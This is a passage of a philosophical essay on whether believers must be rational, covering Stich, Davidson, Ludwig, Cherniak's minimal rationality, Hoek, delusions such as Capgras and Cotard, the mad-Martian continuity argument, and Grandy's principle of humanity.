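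Hegel, whose contradiction about moving things was deliberate, is a harder case for them. Almost anyone would list the principle he rejected as compulsory, yet he used the word "not" competently elsewhere. Perhaps someone who has a concept must get most of the simple inferences involving it right, although she could fail at any one of them. This requirement would rule out the people with the reversed ranking, but it would not give the anthropologist a fixed list of principles to start from.

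Ludwig also argues that the reversed ranking is irrelevant, because nothing in the story suggests that these people have wildly inconsistent beliefs or constantly act against their own interests. Even if such people are possible, they could still be largely rational, which is all he thinks belief requires.

### Minimal rationality

Stich accepts that belief requires at least minimal rationality. Suppose a woman says that it is raining, but also says that the sky is clear, expects to stay dry without an umbrella, and would draw no conclusions from the rain. Eventually we would have no reason to say that she believed it was raining rather than something else, or nothing at all. Stich had already made a similar concession in his paper on Dennett, where he says that we become reluctant to ascribe beliefs to a person who makes an enormous number of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre beliefs.

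Stich thinks it is harmless to concede that believers must be minimally rational, partly because this requirement excludes so little. Everyone who took part in the experiments on reasoning was well above the minimum. Those who misjudged Linda knew what banks and feminists were, and used the description of her to reach an answer. A psychologist can therefore accept the requirement without giving up any of her results.

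Stich also suspects that the limit may depend more on how we describe minds than on any important difference between the minds themselves. He thinks that when we ascribe beliefs to people, we presuppose that they resemble us in relevant ways. If so, the more a woman's reasoning differs from ours, the harder it becomes to say in our own words what she believes, until we no longer can. But nothing in her need change at that point. She may still have mental states that her senses produce and that guide what she does, even though we have no sentences that describe them well. A psychologist who wasn't willing to call these states beliefs could still study how they interact, and might find that they do so very badly.

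Ludwig agrees that there is no precise point at which a creature stops being an agent, but he takes the limit more seriously. We use the notions of belief and desire to make sense of a creature's movements as attempts to reach its goals. If we can't do that, there is no point in supposing that the creature has beliefs at all. Stich could accept this, since he only needs something in the creature to resemble reasoning. I don't think an analysis of the word "belief" can tell us whether that is possible, because it is a question about possible minds.

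Stich's explanation also has critics on the other side. In *Must Reasons be Rational?*, Levin (1988) denies that a creature's beliefs and desires must produce its behaviour in accordance with logic and decision theory, or even by generally reliable principles. But she also denies that the principles must resemble our own, and proposes much weaker conditions for ascribing beliefs and desires. If she is right, we could understand some creatures that are neither very rational nor much like us.

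### The defenders' reply

Davidson and Ludwig think the minimum is too low, but neither thinks people are always rational. In his later papers on irrationality, Davidson tried to explain how someone could act against his better judgment. One of Stich's examples shows the difficulty. Smith knows he is allergic to chocolate and that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and gobbles it down.

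Smith's craving gave him a reason to eat the chocolate, but he had a much better reason not to, and presumably judged that the chocolate wasn't worth the hives. Davidson explains that one mental state can cause another, or cause an action, without being a good reason for it. The craving made Smith set aside his own judgment without giving him a reason to set it aside. Davidson thought that to understand how this is possible, we have to imagine the mind as partly divided, with each part reasonable enough on its own. We can see that Smith acted irrationally because we know what his beliefs and desires gave him most reason to do. So charity, as Davidson understands it, allows for irrational actions and helps us to recognise them.

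This account fits Smith better than it fits the student who agrees that a card has refuted the rule but insists that she didn't need to see it. Smith goes against his own judgment, whereas she defends hers and doesn't seem to notice that her claims conflict. Ludwig allows for this by distinguishing inconsistencies that people recognise from those they don't. Recognised ones are worse, and we don't ordinarily call someone irrational for missing an inconsistency that is hard to discover. Nobody thinks the logician Gottlob Frege was irrational for failing to notice that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent. The student's mistake is much easier to see than Frege's, so it does count against her reasoning, but not against her having beliefs.

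Ludwig then has to show that believers must be *largely* rational, and he acknowledges that the usual considerations don't establish this. The beliefs about drawers and bullets show that an agent's thoughts must have some coherence, but they leave open whether she could reason badly most of the time or hold many inconsistent beliefs. For the stronger conclusion, he has us imagine a creature's attitudes becoming more incoherent step by step, and relies on our growing doubt that it is an agent.

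Even if we share Ludwig's reaction, we can disagree about the reason for it. At each step the creature becomes both less rational and less like us, so Ludwig's series can't show which change makes us hesitate. Stich would say we hesitate because the creature is less like us. The case of the boy at the lemonade stand does separate the two explanations, at least for small errors, since he is irrational in a familiar way and we have no trouble saying what he believes. But he is largely rational, so his case doesn't refute Ludwig.

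Ludwig borrows an analogy from the philosopher Ernest Sosa to explain why the experiments don't threaten his view. Human eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard, but it would be silly to infer that most people can't see. The analogy understates our faults a little. Solving the card test doesn't take superhuman ability, since a few students did it. A common defect such as short-sightedness would be a better comparison, because short-sighted people can see even though an optician can find something wrong with their eyes.

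### Which version the charge fits

One can also defend Quine without claiming that belief requires rationality. The philosopher Roger Gibson (not the Gibson who wrote about Freud and charity) proposed reading Quine's rule as a requirement that translations be psychologically plausible, allow smooth communication, or both. On this reading, a translator should reject a translation on which people contradict themselves, because people rarely do so openly and nobody could carry on a conversation with them if they did. But if psychologists found that people often make a certain mistake, interpreting someone as making it would become plausible. A translator who knew about the Linda experiment would expect people abroad to make the same error. Gibson's version therefore can't make human rationality true by definition, since what is plausible depends partly on what the experiments find.

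The charge fits the claim that believers must be perfectly rational, but it is hard to find a philosopher who consistently holds that claim about belief in the ordinary sense. Dennett wrote passages that commit him to it, though Stich says only that Dennett has "at least flirted" with the argument. But Dennett also advises revising downward from perfect rationality, which would make no sense if believers had to be perfectly rational.

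A fixed bridgehead would make a few errors impossible by definition, errors so elementary that the experiments I have described don't test for them. Davidson and Ludwig's version rules out only thorough irrationality. Stich can't object to it merely for setting a limit by definition, because he accepts a lower limit of the same kind. He disagrees with them about how high the limit is and whether it matters.

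It is hard to say how high their limit is, because nobody has explained how to measure whether someone is "largely" rational. If we count beliefs, almost everyone will pass. The woman who thinks there is a gun in the drawer also believes that the desk isn't alive, that it takes up space, that it is larger than the drawer, and many other things as obvious. She could get wrong every problem that took more than a moment's thought and still be right about nearly everything. Ludwig quotes the psychologist Stuart Sutherland's claim that irrational behaviour is "the norm not the exception". If being largely rational is a matter of counting beliefs, Sutherland could accept Ludwig's constraint without changing his mind about how people reason. Ludwig could avoid this by counting only the occasions on which people have to work something out. But then experiments could refute his claim that believers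 are largely rational, and he would need more than reflection on imaginary cases to support it.

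## Minimal rationality: how much logic a believer needs

Stich accepts that a believer must be minimally rational, an idea he takes from Christopher Cherniak. Cherniak finds the minimum by asking what we have to assume about people to predict what they will do. *Minimal Rationality* opens with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire". The opponent runs to the photograph, as Holmes expected. He could predict this because he knew that the opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. But he also had to assume that the opponent would connect the desire with the belief.

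### Between perfection and nothing

If belief required no logic, knowing a person's beliefs would help us predict what she would say, but almost nothing else. On what Cherniak calls the assent theory, a person believes exactly those statements she would affirm. She could affirm that the house is on fire and that fire destroys photographs, yet draw no conclusion and go on reading.

At the other extreme, a believer would take every action that, according to her beliefs, would help satisfy her desires, which would require her to make every useful inference. Cherniak's counterexample is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether this follows from the axioms of arithmetic and have not found out, but we don't conclude that they never believed the axioms.

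Cherniak's own conditions lie between these extremes:

- A believer would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires.
- She would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from her beliefs that seem useful to her.
- If inconsistencies arose among her beliefs, she would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of them.

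He derives the conditions on inference and consistency from the one on action. For example, a man who lives below a dam might believe that it is raining, and that if it rains the dam will break. If he could never conclude that the dam will break, he could not act on these beliefs by fleeing. If he tolerated every inconsistency, we could not expect him to act on any particular belief, because he might also hold the opposite belief and act on that.

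Cherniak argues for these conditions by elimination. We predict people's behavior from their beliefs. This would be impossible if belief required no rationality, and also if it required perfect rationality, because then nobody would have beliefs. The argument shows that belief requires some rationality but less than perfection, though it doesn't establish how much.

### The cost of perfect consistency

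An economist might reply that people are close enough to perfectly rational for practical purposes, just as real gases come close to obeying the ideal gas laws. Cherniak thinks that in many situations perfect rationality is more like phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things released.

One of Cherniak's later examples shows how far from perfection any finite reasoner must be. To check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, one can write out a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity, and look for a line on which all the beliefs are true. The table has two lines for one proposition, four for two independent propositions, and 2 to the power *n* for *n* of them. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton. With 100 independent propositions, this computer would finish in under three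 months. With 138, which is far fewer than the number of beliefs anyone has, it would have to check about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, taking roughly 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

Truth tables are slow, and much faster methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast for every set. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, because they accept a conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The conjecture remains unproved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. The philosopher Millgram suspects that arguments from computational difficulty are often misconceived for another reason: they address a question that makes sense when one is designing hardware but not when one *is* the hardware. His worry is about using such arguments to tell people how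 to think, but Cherniak's example also supports the simpler claim that people don't in fact check all their beliefs against each other.

He also advises against trying to make every sound inference. That would be irrational, because anyone who tried would neglect more urgent things, such as staying alive.

### Why memory makes some inconsistency normal

People also miss inconsistencies among just two or three beliefs. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains this using psychology's distinction between active and long-term memory. Active memory contains what a person is thinking about now and has room for only about six items. Long-term memory contains everything else she remembers. Beliefs can combine to produce a conclusion only when they are in active memory together.

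In one of Cherniak's examples, a man named Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he looks inside by the light of a match. He isn't suicidal. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, and he knows that the match is burning, since he takes care not to touch the tip. Cherniak suggests that Smith's memory groups the belief about petrol with ways of starting fires and the belief about the match with ways of seeing in the dark. Smith was looking for a light, so only the belief about the match came to mind.

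Someone who thinks believers must be perfectly rational could say that Smith briefly stopped believing one of these things. But then people would change their minds whenever they forgot something, and change them back whenever they remembered it.

Cherniak argues that a large memory has to be divided up in some such way. Nobody has time to search all her beliefs before each decision, so she needs to keep related beliefs together and search only the likely group. As a result, she will often miss a conflict between beliefs in different groups. Her searches will take too long if the groups are too large, and she will often look in the wrong group if they are too small. In Cherniak's words, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." He claims that a creature with a memory like ours could not do without groups, but not that human memory strikes the best balance.

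We hold people to a stricter standard for beliefs they are thinking about. If Smith had both beliefs in mind and still saw no danger, we would begin to doubt that he had understood one of them. Cherniak thinks that any creature with this kind of memory would have to reason better about the beliefs in active memory, because it cannot use one stored belief to correct another. Otherwise, its errors would accumulate until it was no longer rational enough to count as a believer.

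This explains Smith's mistake better than it explains the laboratory results. People who took the selection task had the rule and all four cards in front of them. Most of those who misjudged Linda saw both statements about her on the same list. Their mistakes concerned things they were thinking about at the time, so the stricter standard applies. Cherniak can reply that these inferences are harder than they look, but then he needs a way to tell which inferences are hard.

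### Where the threshold lies

Dennett had raised this problem as an objection. If we don't require perfection, he asked, how could we choose a lower standard, and would we choose it for a particular person, for earthlings or for ten-year-old girls? Cherniak answers that the choice depends on the believer's psychology. We can work out which inferences to expect of her from a theory of which ones she finds easy and a theory of how her memory works.

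If we set the standard by each person's own abilities, though, nobody could fall below it. Someone who could make almost no inferences would find almost none easy, so we would expect her to make almost none. So the standard has to come from something else, such as what is typical of human beings or what an interpreter would ordinarily expect.

Lewis's account of Karl suggests the second of these. The principles that Karl must more or less satisfy to have beliefs come from our everyday theory of persons, which we all use to explain what other people do. On this approach, that theory determines how much logic a believer needs. This would explain why we readily ascribe beliefs to a boy who gives the wrong change, since everyone knows that children make mistakes in arithmetic.

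Everyday psychology is often wrong about which mistakes people make. Few people would guess that 123 out of 128 people would fail a four-card reasoning problem, or that most graduate students in decision science would get the Linda problem wrong. If having beliefs required making every inference that everyday psychology leads us to expect from everyone, the people who failed these problems would have no beliefs.

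Lewis could point to the words "more or less" and say that people still satisfy most of his principles. But we can't work out from everyday psychology how many surprises would be too many. We could instead revise our everyday expectations, and the threshold with them, as experiments reveal more about people. This is closer to Cherniak's view. He says that it isn't useful to regard his conditions as definitional, though they are too central to our theory of belief for a few apparent counterexamples to overturn. If he is right, we can be confident in advance that believers are rational to some degree, but we need psychology to find out how rational human believers are.

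Taken alone, a requirement to make "some" inferences excludes very little. Given enough time, a creature that moved at random would do some things appropriate to any set of beliefs. Cherniak therefore adds that a believer must avoid enough *inappropriate* actions. The inferences must also seem useful, so a creature that could only infer "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining" would not qualify. These additions exclude the random creature and the man below the dam who never draws a conclusion, but they don't exclude anyone who took part in the experiments.

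Cherniak also leaves open whether any particular inference is required, even from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining" to "the dam will break". The answer affects how much psychologists could discover. According to *The Universality of Logic*, if every rational creature must have certain logical abilities, no correct theory of a rational creature could describe those abilities as too difficult for it. Some inferences do seem automatic. In an example from Kaplan and Schubert (2000), a person who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog. Kaplan and Schubert complain that many formal theories of belief avoid assuming perfect logic but, as a result, cannot predict even this belief.

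### Beliefs as answers to questions

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek proposes a precise rule for which consequences of a belief a person must see. He treats every belief as an answer to a question. A question sorts the ways the world might be into groups, one for each complete answer. "What is Jess's address?" sorts them more finely than "What street does Jess live on?", so a complete answer to the first also answers the second. Hoek therefore calls the second question part of the first.

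His rule is that a person's beliefs about a question must match her beliefs about each of its parts. If you believe that Beth lives at 22 Broad Street, you must believe that she lives on Broad Street. And if you are unsure whether her address is 22 Broad Street or 22 High Street, you can't have made up your mind about which street she lives on. But the rule doesn't require you to ask any further questions. King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, yet he had no belief about avoiding *nuclear* war, because nobody in his time could have asked about it.

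The rule also separates the inconsistencies a minimally rational person can have from those she can't. Suppose Joe believes that he is free on Wednesday, that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, and that the party is on Wednesday. Joe can hold all three beliefs because they answer three questions with no part in common. But once he asks whether he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday, he can't answer both yes and no.

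Hoek thinks this improves on theories that divide the mind into separate compartments. If one compartment can contain a belief and another its denial, we can't infer anything about what someone doesn't believe from what she does believe. On his account, beliefs about overlapping questions have to agree wherever the questions overlap.

However, how strict the rule is depends on which questions we take beliefs to answer. In Hoek's example, nobody minimally rational could believe both that Jill and Jack are over twenty-one and that Jane and Jill are under eighteen, because the two beliefs give conflicting answers to how old Jill is. A barman might instead believe that Jill is over twenty-one and that she is under eighteen, holding each belief only as an answer to whether it is true. Neither question is part of the other, and they share no part that distinguishes any possibilities. By Hoek's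 definitions, the barman is minimally rational as long as he never considers how old Jill is. An interpreter could therefore avoid ascribing a blatant contradiction to him by assigning his beliefs to these narrower questions.

The rule also fails to count the Linda answers as irrational, because ranking a statement as more probable is not the same as believing it. Hoek acknowledges that more work is needed to show that his constraints are strong enough to support everyday predictions. He also describes a standard that normal adults mostly meet, not a minimum that anyone must meet to have beliefs.

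### What people do when they notice an inconsistency

Lewis said he had once believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini focuses on how someone in this position responds to noticing the conflict. We would expect him to feel uncomfortable and give up one of the beliefs. On her view, a state of mind is a belief only if it responds to detected incoherence in roughly this way, though the detection need not be conscious.

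She presents this as a middle course. If beliefs had to be mostly rational, we would have to deny that people believe many things they seem to believe. But if a belief could be irrational in every respect, we could no longer distinguish believing something from imagining it or assuming it for the sake of argument. Her test case is Andrew, who seems persuaded that people who don't look each other in the eye when they clink glasses will have seven years of bad sex. Andrew knows this is false, and the conflict doesn't bother him. The philosopher Andrew Huddleston regards such superstitions as "naughty" beliefs. Bergamaschi Ganapini says they are not beliefs at all, because Andrew feels no pressure to resolve the conflict.

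Her evidence comes partly from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with each other or with their behavior. In one experiment, children who were told not to play with a toy came to like it less. Other studies suggest that people sometimes become surer of a belief after reading evidence against it, though later work has cast doubt on this. Both reactions would remove a conflict without making the person's beliefs more accurate. So someone can meet this requirement while reasoning very badly about evidence.

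The requirement excludes at least Andrew's superstition. It is less clear what it implies about the people who agreed that card (d) refuted the rule but insisted that they had needed to see only card (a). Bergamaschi Ganapini could say that they had not detected the conflict. But if discomfort is the only evidence of detection, no experiment could identify someone who detects a conflict and is content to leave it. A researcher would need another sign of detection, such as whether the person can explain in her own words why the two claims seem to conflict.

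Hegel could have passed that test. He knew that most people would find his claim about moving things contradictory, and he very probably believed it. Bergamaschi Ganapini would do better to say that he saw no incoherence in the claim, because he rejected the principle that contradictions are always false. But then what counts as incoherent for believers depends partly on the logic they accept, so Bergamaschi Ganapini's requirement could not guarantee that all believers share any particular principle of logic.

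## Delusions and imagined madmen as tests of the minimum

People who get the Linda problem wrong are still well above any minimum level of rationality that philosophers have proposed for believers. People with delusions seem to come closer to that minimum, because some of them sincerely assert things that everything around them contradicts.

In the Capgras delusion, a patient says that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. Gramling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Reality*, describe a 39-year-old man with an old brain injury who came to an emergency department believing that someone had switched his father for a double. According to *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, the patient in the original report, Mme M., thought that one double after another had replaced her husband, about 80 times.

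In the Cotard delusion, patients say that they are dead or that parts of their bodies don't exist. *Cotard delusion after brain injury* (Young, Robertson, Hellawell and colleagues, 1992) describes a young man with brain damage who became convinced that he was dead. He also had difficulty recognising familiar faces and places. After he left hospital, his mother took him to South Africa. According to Smithies, Lennon and Samuels in *Delusions and Madmen*, he reasoned there that since it was hot and he was dead, he must be in hell.

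That is a fair conclusion for someone who starts from the premise that he is dead. *Cotard Delusion in the Context of Schizophrenia* (Bott, Keller and colleagues, 2016) describes another patient, "Mr. C", who had an argument for the premise itself. He held that life is an attribute of God, and inferred that he, being human, was dead. Both men made inferences from what they accepted, as Cherniak requires of believers, although what they accepted was absurd.

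### Three claims that cannot all be true

Smithies, Lennon and Samuels present the problem as three claims:

1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. If delusions are beliefs, they violate even minimal standards of rationality.
3. All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Anyone who accepts two of these has to reject the third. Psychiatrists' definitions don't help much with the choice. The American Psychiatric Association defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, but Bell (2003) complained in *Beliefs About Delusions* that an earlier edition of the association's manual didn't justify calling them beliefs.

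The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft deny that delusions are beliefs. On their view, a patient who says he is Napoleon only imagines it and mistakes his imagining for a belief. Their best evidence is that patients often don't act as if their delusions were true. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Delusional Belief*, note that people who claim to be Napoleon rarely try to contact their troops, and that people with Capgras delusion don't try to find out where the missing spouse has gone. Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, defends the opposite view but accepts that this mismatch between what patients say and what they do, known as double bookkeeping, is hard for that view to explain.

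Coltheart and colleagues, who also regard delusions as beliefs, reply that what people do depends on their motives as well as their beliefs. Illness often disturbs a patient's emotions, and he may realise that acting on his delusion would put him in hospital. Some patients do act on their delusions, occasionally with tragic results. The man in South Africa also combined his delusion with the heat he could really feel to work out where he was. A child pretending to be in a jungle might use the heat in the same way, so one inference doesn't settle whether a delusion is a belief. But the child stops pretending when someone calls him to dinner, whereas Mr. C insisted for several weeks that he was dead.

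### Why an odd experience is not enough

The psychologist Brendan Maher accepted that delusions are beliefs but thought they were reasonable ones. In his view, patients use normal reasoning to explain very abnormal experiences.

Studies of Capgras delusion partly support him. Most people's skin conducts electricity better when they see a face they know, which is a sign of an emotional response. Coltheart and colleagues describe a 1997 study of five Capgras patients who could recognise every famous face but whose skin responded no more to those faces than to unfamiliar ones. Psychiatric patients with other delusions responded normally. A later study found the same lack of response when Capgras patients saw their own relatives.

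Such a patient sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife but doesn't affect him as his wife should. He would expect this missing response if she were a stranger, so he forms the hypothesis that she is one. Coltheart and colleagues call this a legitimate *abductive* inference, meaning one from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. But the inference only gives him a hypothesis to consider, and he still has to decide whether to believe it.

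People with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, also lack the stronger response to familiar faces, yet they don't have the delusion. If normal reasoning led from the missing response to the belief in an impostor, these people should have the delusion too. Coltheart and colleagues therefore propose two factors. One brings the delusional idea to mind, and the other, a fault in evaluating beliefs, prevents the patient from rejecting it.

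Coltheart and colleagues find a similar contrast in other delusions. A patient known as TH treated mirrors as windows. When someone held an object over his shoulder, he reached into the mirror for it, and he thought his reflection was a stranger. Some other people also treat mirrors as windows but recognize their own reflections. Coltheart and colleagues associate the fault in evaluation with damage to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, though they call their accounts of some delusions, including Cotard, largely speculative.

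The second factor counts against Maher because it means something is wrong with how the patient reasons. Smithies and colleagues add that the impostor hypothesis is a bad explanation even of a very strange experience. Suppose a man initially thinks there is one chance in a billion that a perfect double has replaced his wife, and one in a million that a brain injury has dulled his response to her. If she would seem equally unfamiliar in either case, the injury is still a thousand times more likely.

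A defender of Maher could answer that the two groups of patients may not have the same experience, since a missing skin response isn't itself an experience. Young (2014), in *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion*, discusses recent accounts on which the patient isn't aware of anything odd until he already has the belief, and argues that experience has a larger role. Perhaps a Capgras patient's wife looks like someone else to him, and he believes what he sees. But this would not explain why he also thinks someone abducted her, or why he keeps his belief despite so much evidence against it. Some Cotard patients maintain that they are dead while admitting that their hearts are beating.

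### Irrational, but how irrational?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti accepts that delusions are both beliefs and seriously irrational, so she gives up the rationality constraint. She points out that we ascribe delusions to patients to explain and predict what they do, just as we do with other beliefs. She thinks a *rational* belief should guide action, but she doesn't require this of every belief. Her view faces the problem Bergamaschi Ganapini raised about telling belief from imagination. She argues that sincere assertion isn't a safe test because people are often wrong about their own minds.

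Smithies and colleagues think Bortolotti relies on the constraint she rejects. She says a belief must be connected to the person's other beliefs, sensitive to evidence and apparent in behavior. But presumably these connections have to make some sense, which requires the person to be at least a little rational. If a man's supposed belief that it was raining only ever made him count backwards from ten, nobody would say his behavior showed he believed it.

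Bortolotti also says that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. Recent work supports her. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (2026) notes that mentally healthy people also have beliefs at odds with the evidence, including paranoid ones. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* (2025) argues that some unrealistically optimistic beliefs are hard to distinguish from delusions if we consider only how well the evidence supports them. But the comparison weakens her case against the constraint. A minimum strict enough to exclude delusions will probably exclude many everyday beliefs too, and those beliefs would refute it without any evidence from patients. If the minimum is lax enough to include everyday irrationality, delusions may well meet it.

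Smithies and colleagues therefore deny that delusions fall below the minimum, though they agree that delusions are irrational. Patients respond to evidence to some extent. Coltheart and colleagues report that many patients' conviction comes and goes, and Mr. C improved during treatment that included both drugs and discussions of his reasons, though we can't tell from his case which of these helped.

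Davidson and Ludwig have another reason not to worry about Capgras delusion. They require a *person* to be largely rational, whereas the third claim in the list requires this of every belief. Someone can be wrong about his wife and sensible about nearly everything else. The psychologist Andrew Young and the philosopher Tony Stone describe such patients as having "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality".

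Not every patient fits this description. Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026) report on an 88-year-old man who became confused after a suicide attempt and repeatedly said that he was dead and had been cremated. While he was disoriented, an interpreter might have doubted whether he meant anything definite by this. But he kept saying it when he was relatively lucid. More of what he said and did would have made sense then, which makes it easier to take him at his word.

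### From patients to madmen

If even delusions meet the minimum, there may be no counterexample among real people. Smithies and colleagues try to construct an imaginary one in stages. They call this the continuity argument.

Actual Capgras patients differ in how they behave. Some are hostile to the supposed impostor, but others show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the replacement. In some cases, what the patient says is almost the only sign of a belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer to whether such a patient has the belief. Smithies and colleagues think he plainly does, because his sincere assertions express a feeling of conviction, and being disposed to have this feeling is enough for belief. Other people seem to give assertion similar weight. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites studies across several languages and cultures in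 which people judged that someone believed what she sincerely asserted, even when her behavior suggested otherwise.

Smithies and colleagues next imagine a patient with "super-Capgras" delusion. Whenever he thinks about his wife, he feels utterly convinced that she is an impostor, but the conviction has no intelligible basis in evidence and no sensible effect on what he says, does or infers. It might make him whistle, or have no effect at all. They adapt the idea from Lewis, who accepted that a madman could feel pain just as we do, even though his pain had quite different causes and effects. They see no reason why a feeling of conviction couldn't also occur without playing its usual role.

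Smithies and colleagues then extend the madness to all the man's beliefs, so that none of his convictions plays even a minimally rational role, and then to every member of his species. The most extreme case is a mad Martian, the only one of its kind, whose convictions feel just like ours. They claim only that we can conceive of such creatures without contradiction, not that such creatures are possible. That would be enough to refute the view that believers must be rational because of what "belief" means.

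The argument depends on how we understand the word "belief". Lewis treats it like the word "gluon". A gluon is whatever does what physicists say gluons do, and a belief is whatever does roughly what beliefs do according to everyday psychology. Smithies and colleagues reply that we also know belief from our own experience. A person can know what it is like to feel sure of something without a theory of what causes that feeling or what it leads to, and can then imagine a creature in which the same feeling has very different causes and effects.

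This helps to explain why Ludwig draws the opposite conclusion when he considers his own series of increasingly incoherent creatures, which he describes only from the outside. Smithies and colleagues make their creature just as incoherent but stipulate that it still feels convinced. Anyone who thinks this feeling is enough for belief will have no reason to stop attributing beliefs at any point in the series.

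### What Lewis can reply

Lewis could accept everything up to the mad species. In his later postscript, he allowed that a madman may have a belief because he is in a state that normally plays that belief's role in others of his kind. This covers one madman among sane people, but not a species made up entirely of madmen. Smithies and colleagues find it bizarre that whether a Martian feels convinced of something should depend on what happens inside other Martians. Lewis took this objection seriously, but he didn't think a theory like his could fully accommodate both the intuition behind it and the possibility of madmen.

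He has a stronger reply if he asks what the Martian's convictions are *about*. The man with super-Capgras delusion still has ordinary beliefs about wives, faces and strangers, so we can sensibly say that his conviction is about his wife. The Martian has no such background. None of its convictions leads sensibly to any other or fits what the Martian sees. As with Davidson's gun in the drawer, we would have no reason to say that any of them is about one thing rather than another.

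Smithies and colleagues answer that the content of a conviction may depend on how it feels, perhaps together with its causal relations to the outside world. Being convinced that it will rain does feel different from being convinced that it won't. But the last stages of their argument need a theory of content, which they leave for another occasion. Without one, a defender of Lewis can say that we have imagined a creature with a strong feeling of certainty and then supplied the beliefs ourselves.

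Lewis could also object that a continuous series can still have a limit. A man who loses his hairs one at a time eventually becomes bald, though no single hair makes the difference. Smithies and colleagues accept that a minimum could be vague, but they think it would be arbitrary to place it just below the most irrational human beings. Lewis can reply that he places it where everyday psychology stops being useful for explaining what people do, and that this reason doesn't depend on how irrational human beings happen to be.

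Lewis even said he didn't need the constraint to be true by definition, as long as it was "very firmly built into our common system of belief". On this weaker version, a conceivable exception wouldn't matter much, since we can conceive of exceptions to many things we firmly believe.

Case reports can establish that a patient sincerely says he is dead, what he infers from it, whether he acts on it, and which brain injuries tend to accompany the delusion. They can refute the claim that believers are perfectly rational, or that people always act on what they believe. But to write such a report, a psychiatrist has to be able to tell what the patient believes, and to do that she relies on his words having their usual meanings and on enough of his behavior making sense. If nothing he said or did made sense, she could report that he was severely disturbed, but not that he thought his wife was an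 impostor. So no psychiatrist could identify a believer with no rationality at all, and anyone who thinks there could be one has to argue from what we can conceive.

If Smithies and colleagues were right, the mad Martians would have beliefs, but the same difficulty would prevent an interpreter watching them from ever finding out which ones. She would still need to assume some rationality in anyone whose beliefs she hoped to identify, even if having beliefs didn't require it.

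## The principle of humanity: attributing the errors one should expect

An interpreter has to assume something about the people she interprets, but she could assume only that they are human, not that they are rational, and expect them to go wrong where humans usually do. Richard Grandy proposed this in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) and called it the principle of humanity. Under this principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to someone should relate to each other and to the world in a way as similar as possible to the way ours do.

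### Putting oneself in another's place

Grandy began from Quine's version of charity, which he read as telling translators to agree with the locals as far as possible about obvious truths. According to Gibson's work on Freud and charity, Grandy thought this was right but not general enough. Obviousness comes in degrees, and it depends on where a person is looking and on her expectations, instruments and past experience. A sailor with binoculars can see at once that a boat is a ketch, while a visitor squinting into the sun cannot. So the more obvious a matter is to the speaker, the more a translator should worry about disagreeing with her.

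Grandy based the principle on his view of what interpretation is for. He thought we want to know what people believe and desire so that we can predict and explain what they do, which requires a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Decision theory offers one, but Grandy thought we don't use it in practice, apparently because we never know anyone's whole system of beliefs and desires. Instead, we use ourselves as the model. We imagine having some of the other person's beliefs and desires, consider what we would do, and expect her to do the same.

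Philosophers call this simulation. Godfrey-Smith's *Folk Psychology as a Model* contrasts it with the view that we interpret people by applying a theory of how minds work. The idea is older than Grandy's paper. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994) finds it in R. G. Collingwood's work from the 1940s, when philosophers were arguing about the methods of history and the social sciences.

Simulation works only if the two minds are alike. If a stranger's beliefs led to actions very differently from how ours do, imagining ourselves in her place would not help us predict what she would do. Grandy therefore rejects interpretations that give people such minds. Gibson takes him to imply that a creature whose states were related so differently would have no beliefs. But the argument from prediction shows only that we couldn't predict the creature by simulation.

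### The man at the party

Gibson illustrates Grandy's case against charity with a party. Someone near Paul calls the man beside him Ron and says he is a philatelist. Paul mishears and tells you, "John is a philosopher." A philosopher named John happens to be in the garden, but Paul can't see or hear him and has never had anything to do with him.

It is much more natural to say that Paul is talking about Ron and is mistaken than to say that he is talking about John, the man in the garden, even though the second interpretation would make more of his beliefs true. Grandy's explanation is that people generally form beliefs about objects they have had some causal contact with, however indirect. Paul has had such contact with Ron but not with John, so nothing could explain his having a belief about John. His mishearing easily explains a false belief about Ron. Grandy concludes that we should attribute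 to him "an explicable falsehood" and not "a mysterious truth".

The same thing can happen with a description. Suppose a guest sees a man drinking water from a martini glass and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man with a martini is a philosopher out of sight in the garden. Taken literally, her words are true of him. But if she wants to talk philosophy, she will walk over to the man with the water. An interpreter who took her belief to be about the man in the garden would make it true but wrongly predict where she will go.

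### What humanity allows

Paul is wrong about a fact, but the dispute with the psychologists is about errors of reasoning. The philosopher Edward Stein reads Grandy's principle as covering those errors too. On his reading, which Gibson accepts, an interpreter may attribute patterns of reasoning that break the norms, as long as people do reason in those ways.

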